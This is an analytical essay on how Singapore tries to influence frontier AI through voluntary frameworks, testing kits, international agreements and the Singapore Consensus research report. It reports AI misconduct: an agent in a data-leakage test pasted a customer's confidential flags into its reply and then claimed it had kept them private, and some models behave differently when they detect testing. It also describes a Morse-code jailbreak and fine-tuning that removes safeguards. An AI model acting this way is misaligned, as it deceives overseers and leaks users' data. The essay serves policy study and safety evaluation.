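# How Singapore tries to influence frontier AI without building it

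## Why does Singapore seek influence over frontier AI without a general AI law?

Singapore, a city-state of a little over six million people, has no general AI law, and nobody there builds frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Those models come mainly from a few American and Chinese companies. Since 2019, Singapore's government has written guidance for companies that use AI, built software for testing it, and brought foreign scientists and officials together to discuss its safety. The government hopes that some of this work will reach the companies that build the strongest models.

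Singapore's small market limits its power to influence frontier AI through law. Its firms and public agencies use models trained abroad, under whatever rules the developers' home governments set. If Singapore put strict duties on those developers, they might change their models to comply, or they might leave so small a market. If they left, Singaporeans would lose the product and the model would stay the same for everyone else. *Assurance as Infrastructure* (Lim How Khang, 2026) states that a country as small and open to trade as Singapore will not change how developers build these models just by passing laws at home. The risk of losing access is harder to judge, because Singapore has never imposed such duties and nobody knows how the companies would respond.

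The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), under the minister Josephine Teo, leads on policy. A government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), runs most of the programmes, and its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, develops testing tools and standards with companies. The Singapore AI Safety Institute tests AI models for safety risks.

Manoj Harjani gives most of this chronology in *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*, a 2025 essay in Issues in Science and Technology. IMDA launched a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, and a National AI Strategy came out later that year. AI Verify, a voluntary testing kit, followed in 2022. In 2023 Singapore updated the strategy and signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain. It published a second voluntary framework, on generative AI, in May 2024, and started a pilot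 scheme for testing generative AI applications at the Paris summit in February 2025. Later in 2025 it convened the researchers who wrote the Singapore Consensus, a report on priorities for safety research.

Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing intelligence*, call this approach "quasi-regulation", in which a government presses businesses to follow rules that have no legal force. They read the 2019 launch, which IMDA staged at the World Economic Forum, as both advertising that Singapore was open for business and warning that it would insist on some minimum standards.

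### Teo's reasoning

Teo explained the government's thinking most fully in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. When a moderator asked how a small state can manage as American and Chinese technology diverge, Teo answered that Singapore must remain a "trusted node", according to MDDI's transcript, *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Fireside Chat on AI* (2026). Teo's argument is roughly that owners of advanced technology worry that buyers will misuse it or pass it on, so a country where that seldom happens can keep buying. This requires a government to act in a "consistent and principled way", so that others can predict what it will do. Teo thinks small states can do this as well as large ones.

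Teo gave 5G as an example. Singapore treats the choice of 5G equipment as a commercial decision for the mobile operators, who weigh performance, security and resilience within local rules. The results may suit one foreign power or another, but Teo said they "always align with our own interests".

This argument about access explains why Singapore wants to stay on good terms with the owners of the technology, but it does little to explain how access turns into influence over what they build. A strict, well-enforced statute might make a chip exporter trust a country more, so the case against a general AI law needs a different argument.

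Teo gave part of the answer in the same conversation, when the moderator asked how productivity gains could become shared prosperity. Teo replied that people sometimes want to regulate AI to slow it down, that safety guardrails are important, and that it is "unrealistic" to expect AI regulation to deal with things like social inequality. For those problems, Teo pointed to housing, healthcare, education and help with changing jobs. Citing this as an argument against safety rules for frontier models would stretch Teo's point.

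In Jakarta on 17 June, Teo discussed "AI sovereignty", a phrase many governments use for owning models and data centres. According to AsiaOne's *Choose value over origin* (2026), Teo defined it as the freedom to make good choices, judging a product by its performance, price, security and resilience and caring less whether it comes "from country A or country B". Teo added that a country should keep several suppliers so that it never depends on one. This definition is convenient for Singapore, which can be sovereign in this sense without building frontier models. Teo also described a plan for "nutrition labels" that would state an AI application's purpose and limits. The labels would probably be voluntary at first, and the government would assess whether they worked before deciding on further steps. Singapore's AI policy repeatedly follows this pattern of starting with voluntary measures and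 perhaps making them compulsory later.

The third set of remarks, at the United Nations in New York on 22 September, dealt with the purpose of Singapore's AI policy. AsiaOne's *Public good is Singapore's 'North Star' for its AI vision* (2026) reports Teo's account of the policy's vision statement, "AI for the public good, for Singapore and the world". The statement mentions the world because other countries might adopt and expand what Singapore tries at home. Teo added that no country can deal with AI safety alone, so Singapore works with partners that have set up their own safety institutes. A small country could have a large effect this way if it shows that something works and others copy it, but it is unclear whether frontier developers would be among those who copy it.

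Outside observers suggest further reasons. Allen and colleagues think Singapore prefers soft law "in some (possibly large) measure" because it is steering between the United States and China, though they say a proper analysis lies beyond their article. Lim adds that predictable rules attract international firms, and that Singapore, which is short of workers, wants companies to adopt AI quickly. These motives are plausible and fit what Teo says. But in these three appearances, Teo did not argue in those terms for Lim's claim that domestic law cannot change frontier models or for Allen and colleagues' claim that soft law is a way of handling the great powers.

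### Where Singapore does legislate

Although Singapore has no general AI law, it passes laws against particular harms, whatever technology causes them, and Lim lists cases in which it has used them. The data protection commission has published enforcement decisions since 2016, and penalties in its best-known case, over the health group SingHealth, came to S$1 million. In September 2025 the authorities issued their first implementation directive under the Online Criminal Harms Act, ordering Meta to act on scams that impersonate people. By early 2026 they had issued three more, to Meta, Apple and Google. Allen and colleagues point out that people who suffer injury or loss through an AI system can also sue under the ordinary law of contract and negligence.

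Parliament can move fast when existing law leaves a gap. In late 2024 it took about five weeks to pass a ban on deepfakes of candidates in online election advertising. A 2025 act lets the police temporarily restrict a person's banking if they have reason to think the person is about to send money to a scammer.

The latest addition is a law on data centres, which Parliament passed on 7 October 2026 (CNA, *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability*, 2026). Operators now need a licence if their centre has a critical IT load, roughly the power its computing equipment draws, of at least 3 megawatts. MPs backed the bill but asked how it would affect competitiveness. Singapore is therefore willing to impose binding duties on the AI industry when the industry's data centres are in the country.

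The European Union, by contrast, has a single law covering all sectors, the Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which focuses on high-risk uses. Brazil and South Korea have followed the same pattern. The EU also has around 450 million people, which makes it a much harder market for companies to abandon. Singapore's ministers reject the view that their approach is laxer. When a television interviewer at Davos in 2025 called Singapore "pretty relaxed" about AI, the deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, answered that it has "an elaborate code of conduct" and keeps a "very light touch" in regulation so that it can adjust as the technology changes.

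Harjani, who reports that exchange, doubts that the light touch will be enough. Harjani sees three challenges ahead and ranks steering between China and the United States as perhaps the most daunting. Another is deliberate misuse. Debate about AI governance mostly deals with accidental harm, such as bias in training data, and neglects people who set out to fool or manipulate a system, for instance by attacking the face recognition that controls a door. Harjani also thought that Singapore had kept out of the debate on superintelligence and might not be able to for long. (That was in mid-2025, before the government came out for international rules.)

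The government's best reply is probably that it can pass a law in five weeks. A state that can legislate so quickly gives up less by waiting than one that needs years, and it learns what works before making anything compulsory. But as Lim, who broadly favours Singapore's approach, concedes, this reply holds only for harms that occur in Singapore and for which someone there can be held responsible. If a frontier model is itself faulty, or someone abroad uses one for a cyberattack, there may be no company in Singapore that deployed it and no regulator whose sector it falls in. Harjani is right that voluntary guidance leaves this gap, but it is less clear that a general AI act would close it, because the developer would still be in California or Hangzhou.

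### The chip restrictions of November 2026

Nine months after Teo's talk in New Delhi, the US government put Singapore on a list of places that it no longer trusted with advanced chips on the old terms. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security made this change in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies at once while the bureau collects comments.

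Anyone who exports advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or transfers them within those countries, now needs a US licence. Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if the seller meets certain reporting requirements. A separate provision requires suppliers to get a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US measure of chip performance, or about 750 Nvidia H100 processors. Centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The provision does not cover recommendation systems for online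 shops and social networks.

The bureau said it listed the five countries because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips might end up with someone other than the declared buyer. The case of Megaspeed, a cloud computing company headquartered in Singapore, prompted this concern. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports the allegation that Megaspeed passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 23 November the Commerce Department moved to put it and six related companies on the Entity List. The department is likely to refuse most licence applications for American technology involving companies on that list.

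Trade figures may make Singapore look worse than it is. Tham (2026), in *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, cites 2025 statistics in which Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's chip revenue but used only 1% of the chips. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said most of the rest never entered Singapore, because sellers book the sale there and ship the goods straight to their destination. He expected some effect on this trade but thought Singapore could manage it. The government was more concerned about the chips that companies use in Singapore.

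Hours after the announcement, MDDI and the trade ministry responded with a joint statement, quoted at length in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). The ministries said they did not "condone" companies using a link with Singapore to get round other countries' export controls, and that they were discussing with Washington how to "facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies". *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong Pei Ting, 2026) reports Wong's later comments in Canberra on 24 November. He said Singapore does not enforce American export controls but does not want to be a conduit for evading them, so it was working on a mechanism through which "America can do its own enforcement".

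American officials had already inspected Megaspeed on site in June 2025, four months after Singapore's police and customs began their own investigation. The prime minister also complained mildly that Singapore had asked the Americans for information and had not received all of it.

Singapore had behaved much as Teo said it should and still lost its unconditional access, which counts against the simple form of the trusted-node argument. But Teo had included a second condition, that technology in Singapore "will not be abused". This depends on what private companies do, including companies that a government may not be watching closely. The Americans had at least an arguable complaint on that condition.

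The exemption is more awkward because, as Garekar notes, it creates two tiers inside Singapore. Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not need a licence, but local operators do. Two data centres under the same Singaporean laws can therefore be treated differently because of who owns them. In June, Teo had said that a product's origin should matter less than its value. In November, the United States sorted buyers in Singapore by origin, and the Singapore government's good record did not exempt local firms.

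Some evidence suggests that Singapore's good relations with the United States did help. Stan (2026), in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*, cites a Semafor report that the US commerce secretary had put off listing Singapore several times, until the department was criticised. If so, good relations may have delayed the listing. On 17 November, Teo and the American official in charge of export controls agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued access. CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'* (2026) reports that on 1 December Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, said the United States was "very impressed" with Singapore's cooperation. A licence requirement already in force is stronger evidence than this praise, but the talks do suggest that Singapore's reputation gets it a hearing when problems arise. That is useful, though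 less than Teo claimed.

The new licence requirement for chips bound for Singapore damages the country's influence over frontier AI less than the headlines implied, because it does not apply to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which are American. *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) quotes Teo, in the week of the announcement, as encouraged that all three were still setting up activities in Singapore. The requirement does apply to Singapore's own operators and to others without an American parent company. Singapore's government also has to keep Washington satisfied, because the bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or a lower standing in the American export control system.

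## How do Singapore's framework and testing tools work, and do they reach frontier developers?

Most of Singapore's AI guidance is for companies that use AI. The main document that also covers the companies building the models is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*, which the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA published in May 2024. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the US Department of Commerce all gave feedback on the framework, so several frontier developers have at least read it. Anthropic is not on the list of contributors.

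### What the 2024 framework asks of developers

The framework has nine parts: accountability, data, development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance, safety research, and AI for the public good. In some of them, governments have more to do than companies. On data, for example, IMDA and the foundation want policymakers to explain how privacy law applies to training, and they leave the copyright dispute for further discussion. Content provenance covers watermarks and other ways of marking AI-generated content.

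The approach to accountability comes from cloud computing, where the provider secures the underlying machines and the customer secures whatever it runs on them. IMDA and the foundation want a similar division for AI, in which responsibility goes to whoever has enough control to prevent the harm. They think model developers should lead in working out the details because they know their models best, while companies that deploy a model should assess the risks of their particular use and add safeguards such as filters. Companies that use a model whose weights anyone can download should get it from a reputable site, to reduce the risk that someone has tampered with it. For harms that this division doesn't cover, the framework suggests indemnities, insurance and more flexible liability law.

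Under the framework, developers should also publish something like a food label for each model, describing its training data, computing infrastructure, test results, safety measures, known risks, intended uses and protection of users' data. Teo's 2026 plan for "nutrition labels" applies the same idea to finished applications. Developers of advanced models that could affect national security or society should tell governments more, and policymakers could set a level of risk above which extra oversight applies. This is the part of the framework closest to regulation of frontier AI, but it doesn't specify what that level should be.

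AI Verify Foundation and IMDA acknowledged that the usual testing methods fall well short. The two main ones are benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Outside testers would at first run the same tests as the developers. Later, bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) could standardise the methods, and testers could earn accreditation.

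The framework bases its approach to incident reporting on cybersecurity practice. It recommends that developers give outside researchers a way to report flaws, then have a fixed period to fix them before the flaws are made public, typically 90 days in the software industry. After an incident, a company might have to notify the public and the government, depending on the severity. The framework does not define "severe" or set a deadline, though it mentions the EU's 15-day limit as a reference point. Singapore has since proposed an incident-reporting pilot.

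The section on safety research covers frontier risks in more detail. It calls for faster work on aligning models with human intentions and on testing them after training for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves or making long-term plans. Companies do most alignment research, so IMDA and the foundation want public institutes in several countries to divide up the work. Singapore's own Digital Trust Centre started in 2022 with S$50 million, which had to cover other trust technologies as well as AI.

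These requests are mild for a frontier developer, and nobody checks whether it meets them. Leading developers were already publishing some of the label's contents when the framework came out, so a company's release of test results today doesn't show whether it is following the framework, its competitors, or its own earlier practice.

### Checking a chatbot with AI Verify

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* is a checklist of 106 checks grouped under 11 principles, ranging from one check for explainability to 17 for safety. For each principle, it describes the outcomes a company should achieve, the processes that lead to them, and the evidence that would show the company had carried out those processes.

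Suppose a Singaporean shop runs a customer-service chatbot on an American company's model and wants to check it for transparency. The desired outcome is that customers can easily find out the chatbot's purpose, limits and risks. One process for achieving this is to write an internal policy on what to tell customers and how. The policy document is the evidence, and once the shop has it, the shop can tick one of the 15 transparency checks.

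The tick shows that someone at the shop has thought about what customers should know. It doesn't show that the chatbot's answers are accurate, and it gives no information about the underlying model, so the shop could switch to a worse model and keep the tick.

To learn how the chatbot behaves, the shop would need technical tests. The first version of AI Verify, from 2022, had some, but only for older kinds of AI. AI Verify Foundation (2023) stated in a primer that the software could not test generative AI and did not set a pass or fail standard. The foundation extended the checklist to generative AI in May 2025, and IMDA published its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) the following January. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of model behind chatbots.

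The kit covers five risks: false answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to defeat a system's safeguards. The shop chooses the risks that matter for its chatbot and sets its own pass marks. It then tests the chatbot as a whole, looks at parts such as its filters if the results are poor, and decides whether to launch. It can do some of this with Project Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's open-source software. The foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* walks through a data-disclosure test in which a second AI model judges the answers and the software gives a grade from A to E.

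An A would mean that the chatbot rarely disclosed sensitive data in response to those prompts. The model might still have produced such data, but the shop's filter blocked it. An E might result from the shop's instructions to the chatbot. The grade applies to the application, so another company using the same model could get a very different one.

IMDA chose to focus on applications, arguing that they affect the public most directly. AI Verify Foundation (2025) complained that most testing dealt with the safety of the underlying models and neglected the products built on them. To help fill that gap, the foundation's 2025 pilot matched 17 companies that deploy generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it means Singapore's best-developed tools are not aimed at frontier developers.

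The self-chosen pass mark is a weakness, since a careless company can set a low one and meet it. IMDA replies that no single standard could suit every application, because a medical tool must be more accurate than one answering general enquiries. That is true, but IMDA could still set a minimum for each type of use. It has a better answer to Harjani's 2025 complaint that AI governance neglected people who deliberately fool a system, because adversarial prompts are now one of the five risks. Two of the benchmarks that IMDA recommends for that risk come from Meta and Microsoft, so in this case Singapore is spreading the developers' tests to their customers.

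IMDA's participation figures mostly count companies that helped make the tools, with over 30 in the pilot and more than 60 in the consultation on the starter kit. These figures are evidence of interest, but they do not measure how many companies have completed the AI Verify checklist or changed a product because of it.

### Rules and tests for AI agents

In 2026 Singapore extended this work to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as email and databases. Teo launched a voluntary framework for them in Davos on 22 January. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It says these organisations should limit what an agent can do and which data it can reach, require human approval at important points, test and control the agent throughout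 its life, and train its users. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* points out that the organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, even though the framework is voluntary.

Singapore released a starter kit for testing AI agents on 14 October, after a series of incidents in which agents acted beyond their instructions. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, reports that the kit tests how an agent reaches its result as well as the result itself. Testers check which tools the agent used, what information it opened, whether it kept to its permissions and whether the safeguards worked. IMDA consulted more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

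On the same day IMDA named the first five companies that the AI Verify Foundation had accredited as testers: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. To qualify, a company must show that it can test competently, has a track record and is financially sound. The accreditation puts into practice an idea from the 2024 framework. The field is still small, and the same names recur. Resaro gave feedback on the 2024 framework, and MDDI's press release on the agentic framework quotes Resaro's co-chief executive praising the agentic framework.

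### The test with South Korea

The Singapore AI Safety Institute comes closer to testing the models themselves. With its South Korean counterpart, it examined whether agents leak data during routine work, when nobody is attacking them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 tasks, six from each institute. In one, the agent arranges a meeting with another company, using notes that show its own side is considering suing that company. The agent has to send a summary to everyone who attended the last meeting, but a reminder about the possible lawsuit only to its own colleagues.

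The researchers tested three unnamed large models. Models A and B are closed, and model C has open weights. Each institute built its own testing software and ran each model ten times on every task, for a total of 720 runs. A fourth model played the user and, with separate instructions, judged each run against a list of yes-or-no criteria, some for doing the job correctly and some for handling data safely. The table gives the share of completely correct and completely safe runs from Baek and colleagues.

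| Model | Singapore's tasks, Singapore's software | Singapore's tasks, Korea's software | Korea's tasks, Singapore's software | Korea's tasks, Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

These numbers make the agents' work look worse than it was overall. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, agents met 74% to 94% of the individual criteria for correctness and 80% to 100% of those for safety. But a single mistake can leak a secret. In a task where a pushy customer demanded suppliers' names and prices, models A and C met every correctness criterion in Singapore's runs, but none of those runs was fully safe. Model B was safe throughout. In another task, an agent reasoned that it must not reveal a customer's internal risk flags, but then pasted them into its reply to the customer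 and reported that it had kept them private.

The two sets of software gave results within five percentage points of each other in five of the six comparisons. The exception was model B on Singapore's tasks, where one gave 58% and the other 35%. Almost all of model B's runs on those tasks were fully safe under both sets of software, so the gap came from how often it did the job correctly. The finding that model B handled data most safely therefore looks more reliable than any single percentage.

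Agreement was much worse in the first round, which used 11 tasks and a different mix of models. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that the best model in that round was fully correct and safe in 39% of Singapore's runs and 8% of Korea's. People who rechecked a tenth of the runs disagreed with the AI judge on 18% of the safety verdicts.

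Every model faced the same tasks, so this test reveals something about the models, which AI Verify cannot do. A developer could learn from it, especially as the Singapore AI Safety Institute has released its tasks and testing software. But keeping the models anonymous removes most of the commercial pressure on their developers. A bank that wants the safest agent can't find out which company makes model B, and the makers of A and C aren't publicly embarrassed. The institutes didn't need special access, because they used models available through ordinary programming interfaces.

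Singapore has run similar exercises with others, including one with Japan on making models safer in different languages, which IMDA published in February 2025. Joint testing gives a small institute more staff and a second opinion. So far, the clearest gains have been in testing methods.

### Customers and standards

Singapore's tools might also reach developers through their customers. The online shopping company Shopee, for instance, runs customer-service chatbots on Anthropic's model, Claude. If Shopee tested Claude with a starter kit and found that it leaked data, Anthropic would have a commercial reason to fix it. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models* (Koh, 2026) quotes Anthropic's regional manager, Dale Finlay, as saying that customers in Singapore hold AI to "a really high standard", especially on reliability and security. Singapore uses Claude nearly six times as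 much as its population would predict, which makes it about as large a market as an average country of 35 million people.

Finlay's remarks suggest that Singapore has more influence than its size would imply, but Finlay was speaking at the opening of Anthropic's Singapore office, where compliments to the hosts are to be expected. It would be much better evidence if a Singaporean customer had used these tools to find a fault in Claude and Anthropic had then fixed it. Customers can also solve a problem without involving the developer, by adding a filter or changing supplier.

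Alignment with foreign standards makes the tools easier for international companies to use. Singapore has aligned them mainly through "crosswalks", tables that match items in one framework with those in another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023) hosts a crosswalk between AI Verify and its own AI Risk Management Framework, dated October 2023. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) covers ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. For example, it pairs the standard's controls on AI roles and on reporting concerns with AI Verify's checks on accountability. IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) covers NIST's additional guidance on generative AI.

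A company that has prepared evidence for NIST or ISO can therefore reuse much of it for AI Verify, and the reverse. This saves work but adds little for a frontier developer that already follows the American guidance. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* names Singapore and IMDA as the provider of the 2025 crosswalk and says that NIST staff review submissions before posting them, but listing the tables does not mean that NIST has adopted AI Verify. Wael William Diab, who chairs the ISO/IEC committee on AI, praised the ISO mapping as support for "global harmonisation" and as a sign that more countries are using the standard. This praise was for following an international standard. To shape one, Singapore would have to get its own test methods into it, and IMDA describes the January starter kit as only a first step towards that.

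### The agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic

The most direct way for Singapore to reach frontier developers is to sign agreements with them. IMDA signed one with Microsoft on 12 June 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find serious software flaws by itself, and had given only selected firms access to it. In *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, Lee (2026) reports IMDA's view that earlier access lets trusted partners strengthen their defences.

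The two sides made largely the same promises. According to TechNode Global, they will research agents together, develop tests for AI models, including multilingual ones, and exchange findings and good practice. They will also write a white paper on how governments and infrastructure operators could get access to frontier models for purposes such as safety testing. Microsoft is to help study the terms of access, which is different from granting it. Microsoft is also an odd partner for this work because, as IMDA acknowledged, it isn't a leading frontier developer like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. IMDA said that Microsoft has its own models and sells access to many others, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, through its cloud service. Microsoft has similar agreements with the British and American institutes.

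MDDI signed an agreement directly with a frontier developer, Anthropic, on 14 October. Anthropic pledged technical exchanges with the government on evaluating its models for safety and security. *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety pact* (Young and Yeo, 2026) lists the other subjects as research on AI's economic effects, responsible use by businesses, and use in the public sector. Chng Kai Fong, the ministry's top civil servant, spoke of spreading responsible adoption and building skills in companies and government agencies. Singapore thus offers Anthropic testing experience and help with a market that Anthropic wants.

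Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, said that Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models. This limits the agreement considerably, because an institute that first sees a model on release day can't influence the decision to release it, though it can still find faults for Anthropic to correct. Young and Yeo also report that Sellitto committed to sharing information about incidents with governments "as quickly as we responsibly can", which leaves the timing to Anthropic.

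Since 2023, Anthropic has worked with Singaporean institutions to red-team its models in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. Singapore probably has the most to offer on languages, since a developer in San Francisco may well miss harmful answers in Malay or Tamil. In the week of the signing, Anthropic also held a session with the Singapore AI Safety Institute to train officials and civil society experts in evaluating models. The session was useful for Singapore, but in this case the developer was teaching the evaluators.

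Other governments have comparable deals. Digital Watch's *Anthropic and South Korea partner on AI safety and cybersecurity* describes one that covers testing in Korean and sharing information about cyber threats. Singapore's May 2026 agreement with OpenAI, worth more than S$300 million, mainly covers applying AI, training people and widening access, according to MDDI.

Singapore also has a financial tie to Anthropic through GIC, its sovereign wealth fund, which first invested in a US$13 billion funding round in September 2025 and led a US$30 billion round in February 2026. Koh counts GIC among Anthropic's major backers. A large investor can usually get a meeting with management, but that is different from having a say over safety decisions, and Koh reports no link between the investment and the October agreement. The stake could also make it awkward for the Singapore AI Safety Institute to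 name Claude if it finds a serious fault in the model, because it would be criticising a company in which the state's own fund is a major investor.

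## What does the Singapore Consensus say, and what can it change?

The Singapore Consensus is a report on which technical problems in AI safety most need research. Singapore's agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic each involve one company, but for this report it brought together people from most of the leading American developers and, in the second edition, from several of their Chinese competitors. The two editions came out in May 2025 and July 2026.

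### Writing the 2025 report

The report came out of the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, a one-day meeting on 26 April 2025 that more than 100 people from 11 countries attended. IMDA organised it with MDDI's support, according to the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), a series that began in 2023.

Much of the writing was done before the meeting, when a planning committee of eight prepared a draft. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists three members from American universities, two from Tsinghua University in Beijing, two from the Canadian institute Mila and one from Singapore's Nanyang Technological University. Yoshua Bengio, one of the two from Mila, also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which surveys the evidence and was backed by 33 governments. The committee drew on that report and on more than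 a dozen existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Two of the five people who coordinated the writing worked for IMDA.

Participants commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised the text several times, looking for points of broad agreement. Their account of the process mentions no vote. Where researchers used a term in incompatible ways, the writers picked a working definition without claiming it was the best one. Experts disagreed about whether humans might lose control of AI within several years, and the writers recorded the disagreement without resolving it. Some experts find it implausible, some find it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. The consensus is therefore about what to study, and someone who thinks loss of control is implausible can still agree that researchers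 should check.

The contributors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Others came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. All of them took part as individuals, which probably made it easier for company researchers and officials to join. It also means that OpenAI made no commitment when two of its employees put their names to the report. Neither edition lists a contributor from the US federal government.

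The report came out on 8 May, 12 days after the meeting. Euronews (2025) contrasted it with the Paris summit that February, where the United States and Britain had refused to sign a joint declaration.

### The three research areas

Song and colleagues divide the research into risk assessment, development and control.

Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, so that a developer can decide whether to release a model. Tests can miss dangerous behavior. For example, researchers discovered only after one system's release that it gave bomb-making instructions whenever someone asked in Morse code. No tester can try every code, so Song and colleagues want efficient ways to infer that a model has a rare or hidden ability.

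Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and checking that it does. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but if the weights are downloadable, anyone can train it further. In 2025, a few dozen steps of extra training on harmful data were often enough to undo the safeguards, and researchers were looking for more durable ones.

Control deals with monitoring a system in use and intervening when it misbehaves. The hardest case is a system more capable than its supervisor. One proposal is to have two strong models debate each other in front of a weaker judge, hoping each will expose the other's errors. The Singapore Consensus warns that this might not work for systems beyond human ability. It discusses the problem under a heading about controlling artificial superintelligence, AI far above human level at any cognitive work. Harjani's remark in 2025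 that Singapore had kept out of the superintelligence debate needs qualifying, because the government had at least hosted people who were taking part in it.

### Sharing safety research with rivals

Competitors usually have good reason to keep their research to themselves. Song and colleagues argue that some safety research is an exception, which they call an "area of mutual interest". No company or country gains when an AI system causes an accident or helps a criminal. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for the same customers but cooperate on safety information.

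One example in the Singapore Consensus is the discovery that a new model could be useful to criminals. Suppose an American company finds that its model helps people plan chemical attacks, and a Chinese company is about to release a similar one. The American company would gain very little by staying silent, and a criminal could use the Chinese model against Americans. If the American company warns the Chinese company, the Chinese company can add safeguards before release. The warning makes both sides safer without teaching either how to build a stronger model.

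The argument weakens once the Chinese company asks for details. To check its own model, it would want to know how the Americans got the dangerous answers, but Song and colleagues concede that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities "could be sensitive to share". Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), whose analysis Song and colleagues cite, point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities involve national security information, which could leak to the partner. A warning would be most valuable for these dangers, but governments will also be most reluctant to share the details.

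Song and colleagues suggest that companies and countries pool records of serious AI incidents, as aircraft makers do with accidents. Everyone would gain from the pool, but a company that reports an incident bears the embarrassment alone, so each would prefer that others report first. Aviation doesn't rely on goodwill, because governments investigate crashes whether or not the manufacturer wants them to. Self-interest alone may not be enough to get AI incidents reported either.

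Some safety tools are easier to share. The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of filters that remove child abuse material and instructions for biological weapons from training data. Developers can easily pass these filters on, and none of them benefits from having such content in its data. Another example is hardware that can prove what a chip is running without exposing the company's secrets. Rivals could use it to check each other's promises, though engineers still have to make it efficient and build it into data centres.

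### What changed in 2026

The second exchange took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. Minister Josephine Teo gave the opening speech (Teo, 2026). The committee grew from eight members to 14, and the number from Chinese organisations rose from two to five. It now included an IMDA official and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. People from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei were among the contributors for the first time, which gives the argument about rivals slightly more practical support, although DeepSeek was still absent. As before, contributors spoke only for themselves, as Bengio and colleagues state at the front of the report.

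The biggest change is a fourth research area, societal resilience, which means preparing society for the failures and misuse that nobody prevents. In 2025 the topic had a single paragraph at the end of the chapter on control. Bengio and colleagues gave it its own chapter because misuse and malfunctions had increased. One resilience measure is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which might stop an attacker even after a model has given dangerous advice. The chapter also covers monitoring how AI spreads through society, which used to be part of the control chapter.

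Several subjects no longer have their own headings in the main report, including the science of measurement, off-switches, and corrigibility (the problem of building an agent that lets people correct it or shut it down). Stopping an agent now comes up mainly in the companion report. Research on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer is now listed under control rather than development, as a way of monitoring models in use.

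Bengio and colleagues are also more worried about testing. Some models now detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for developers, saw so much of this in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that it concluded its tests couldn't give reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. Singapore's own tests could be affected too, since an agent that detects a test may handle secrets more carefully than it would in real use. Developers also use their strongest models internally before release, partly to supervise other AI systems, and nobody has verified that these models are trustworthy.

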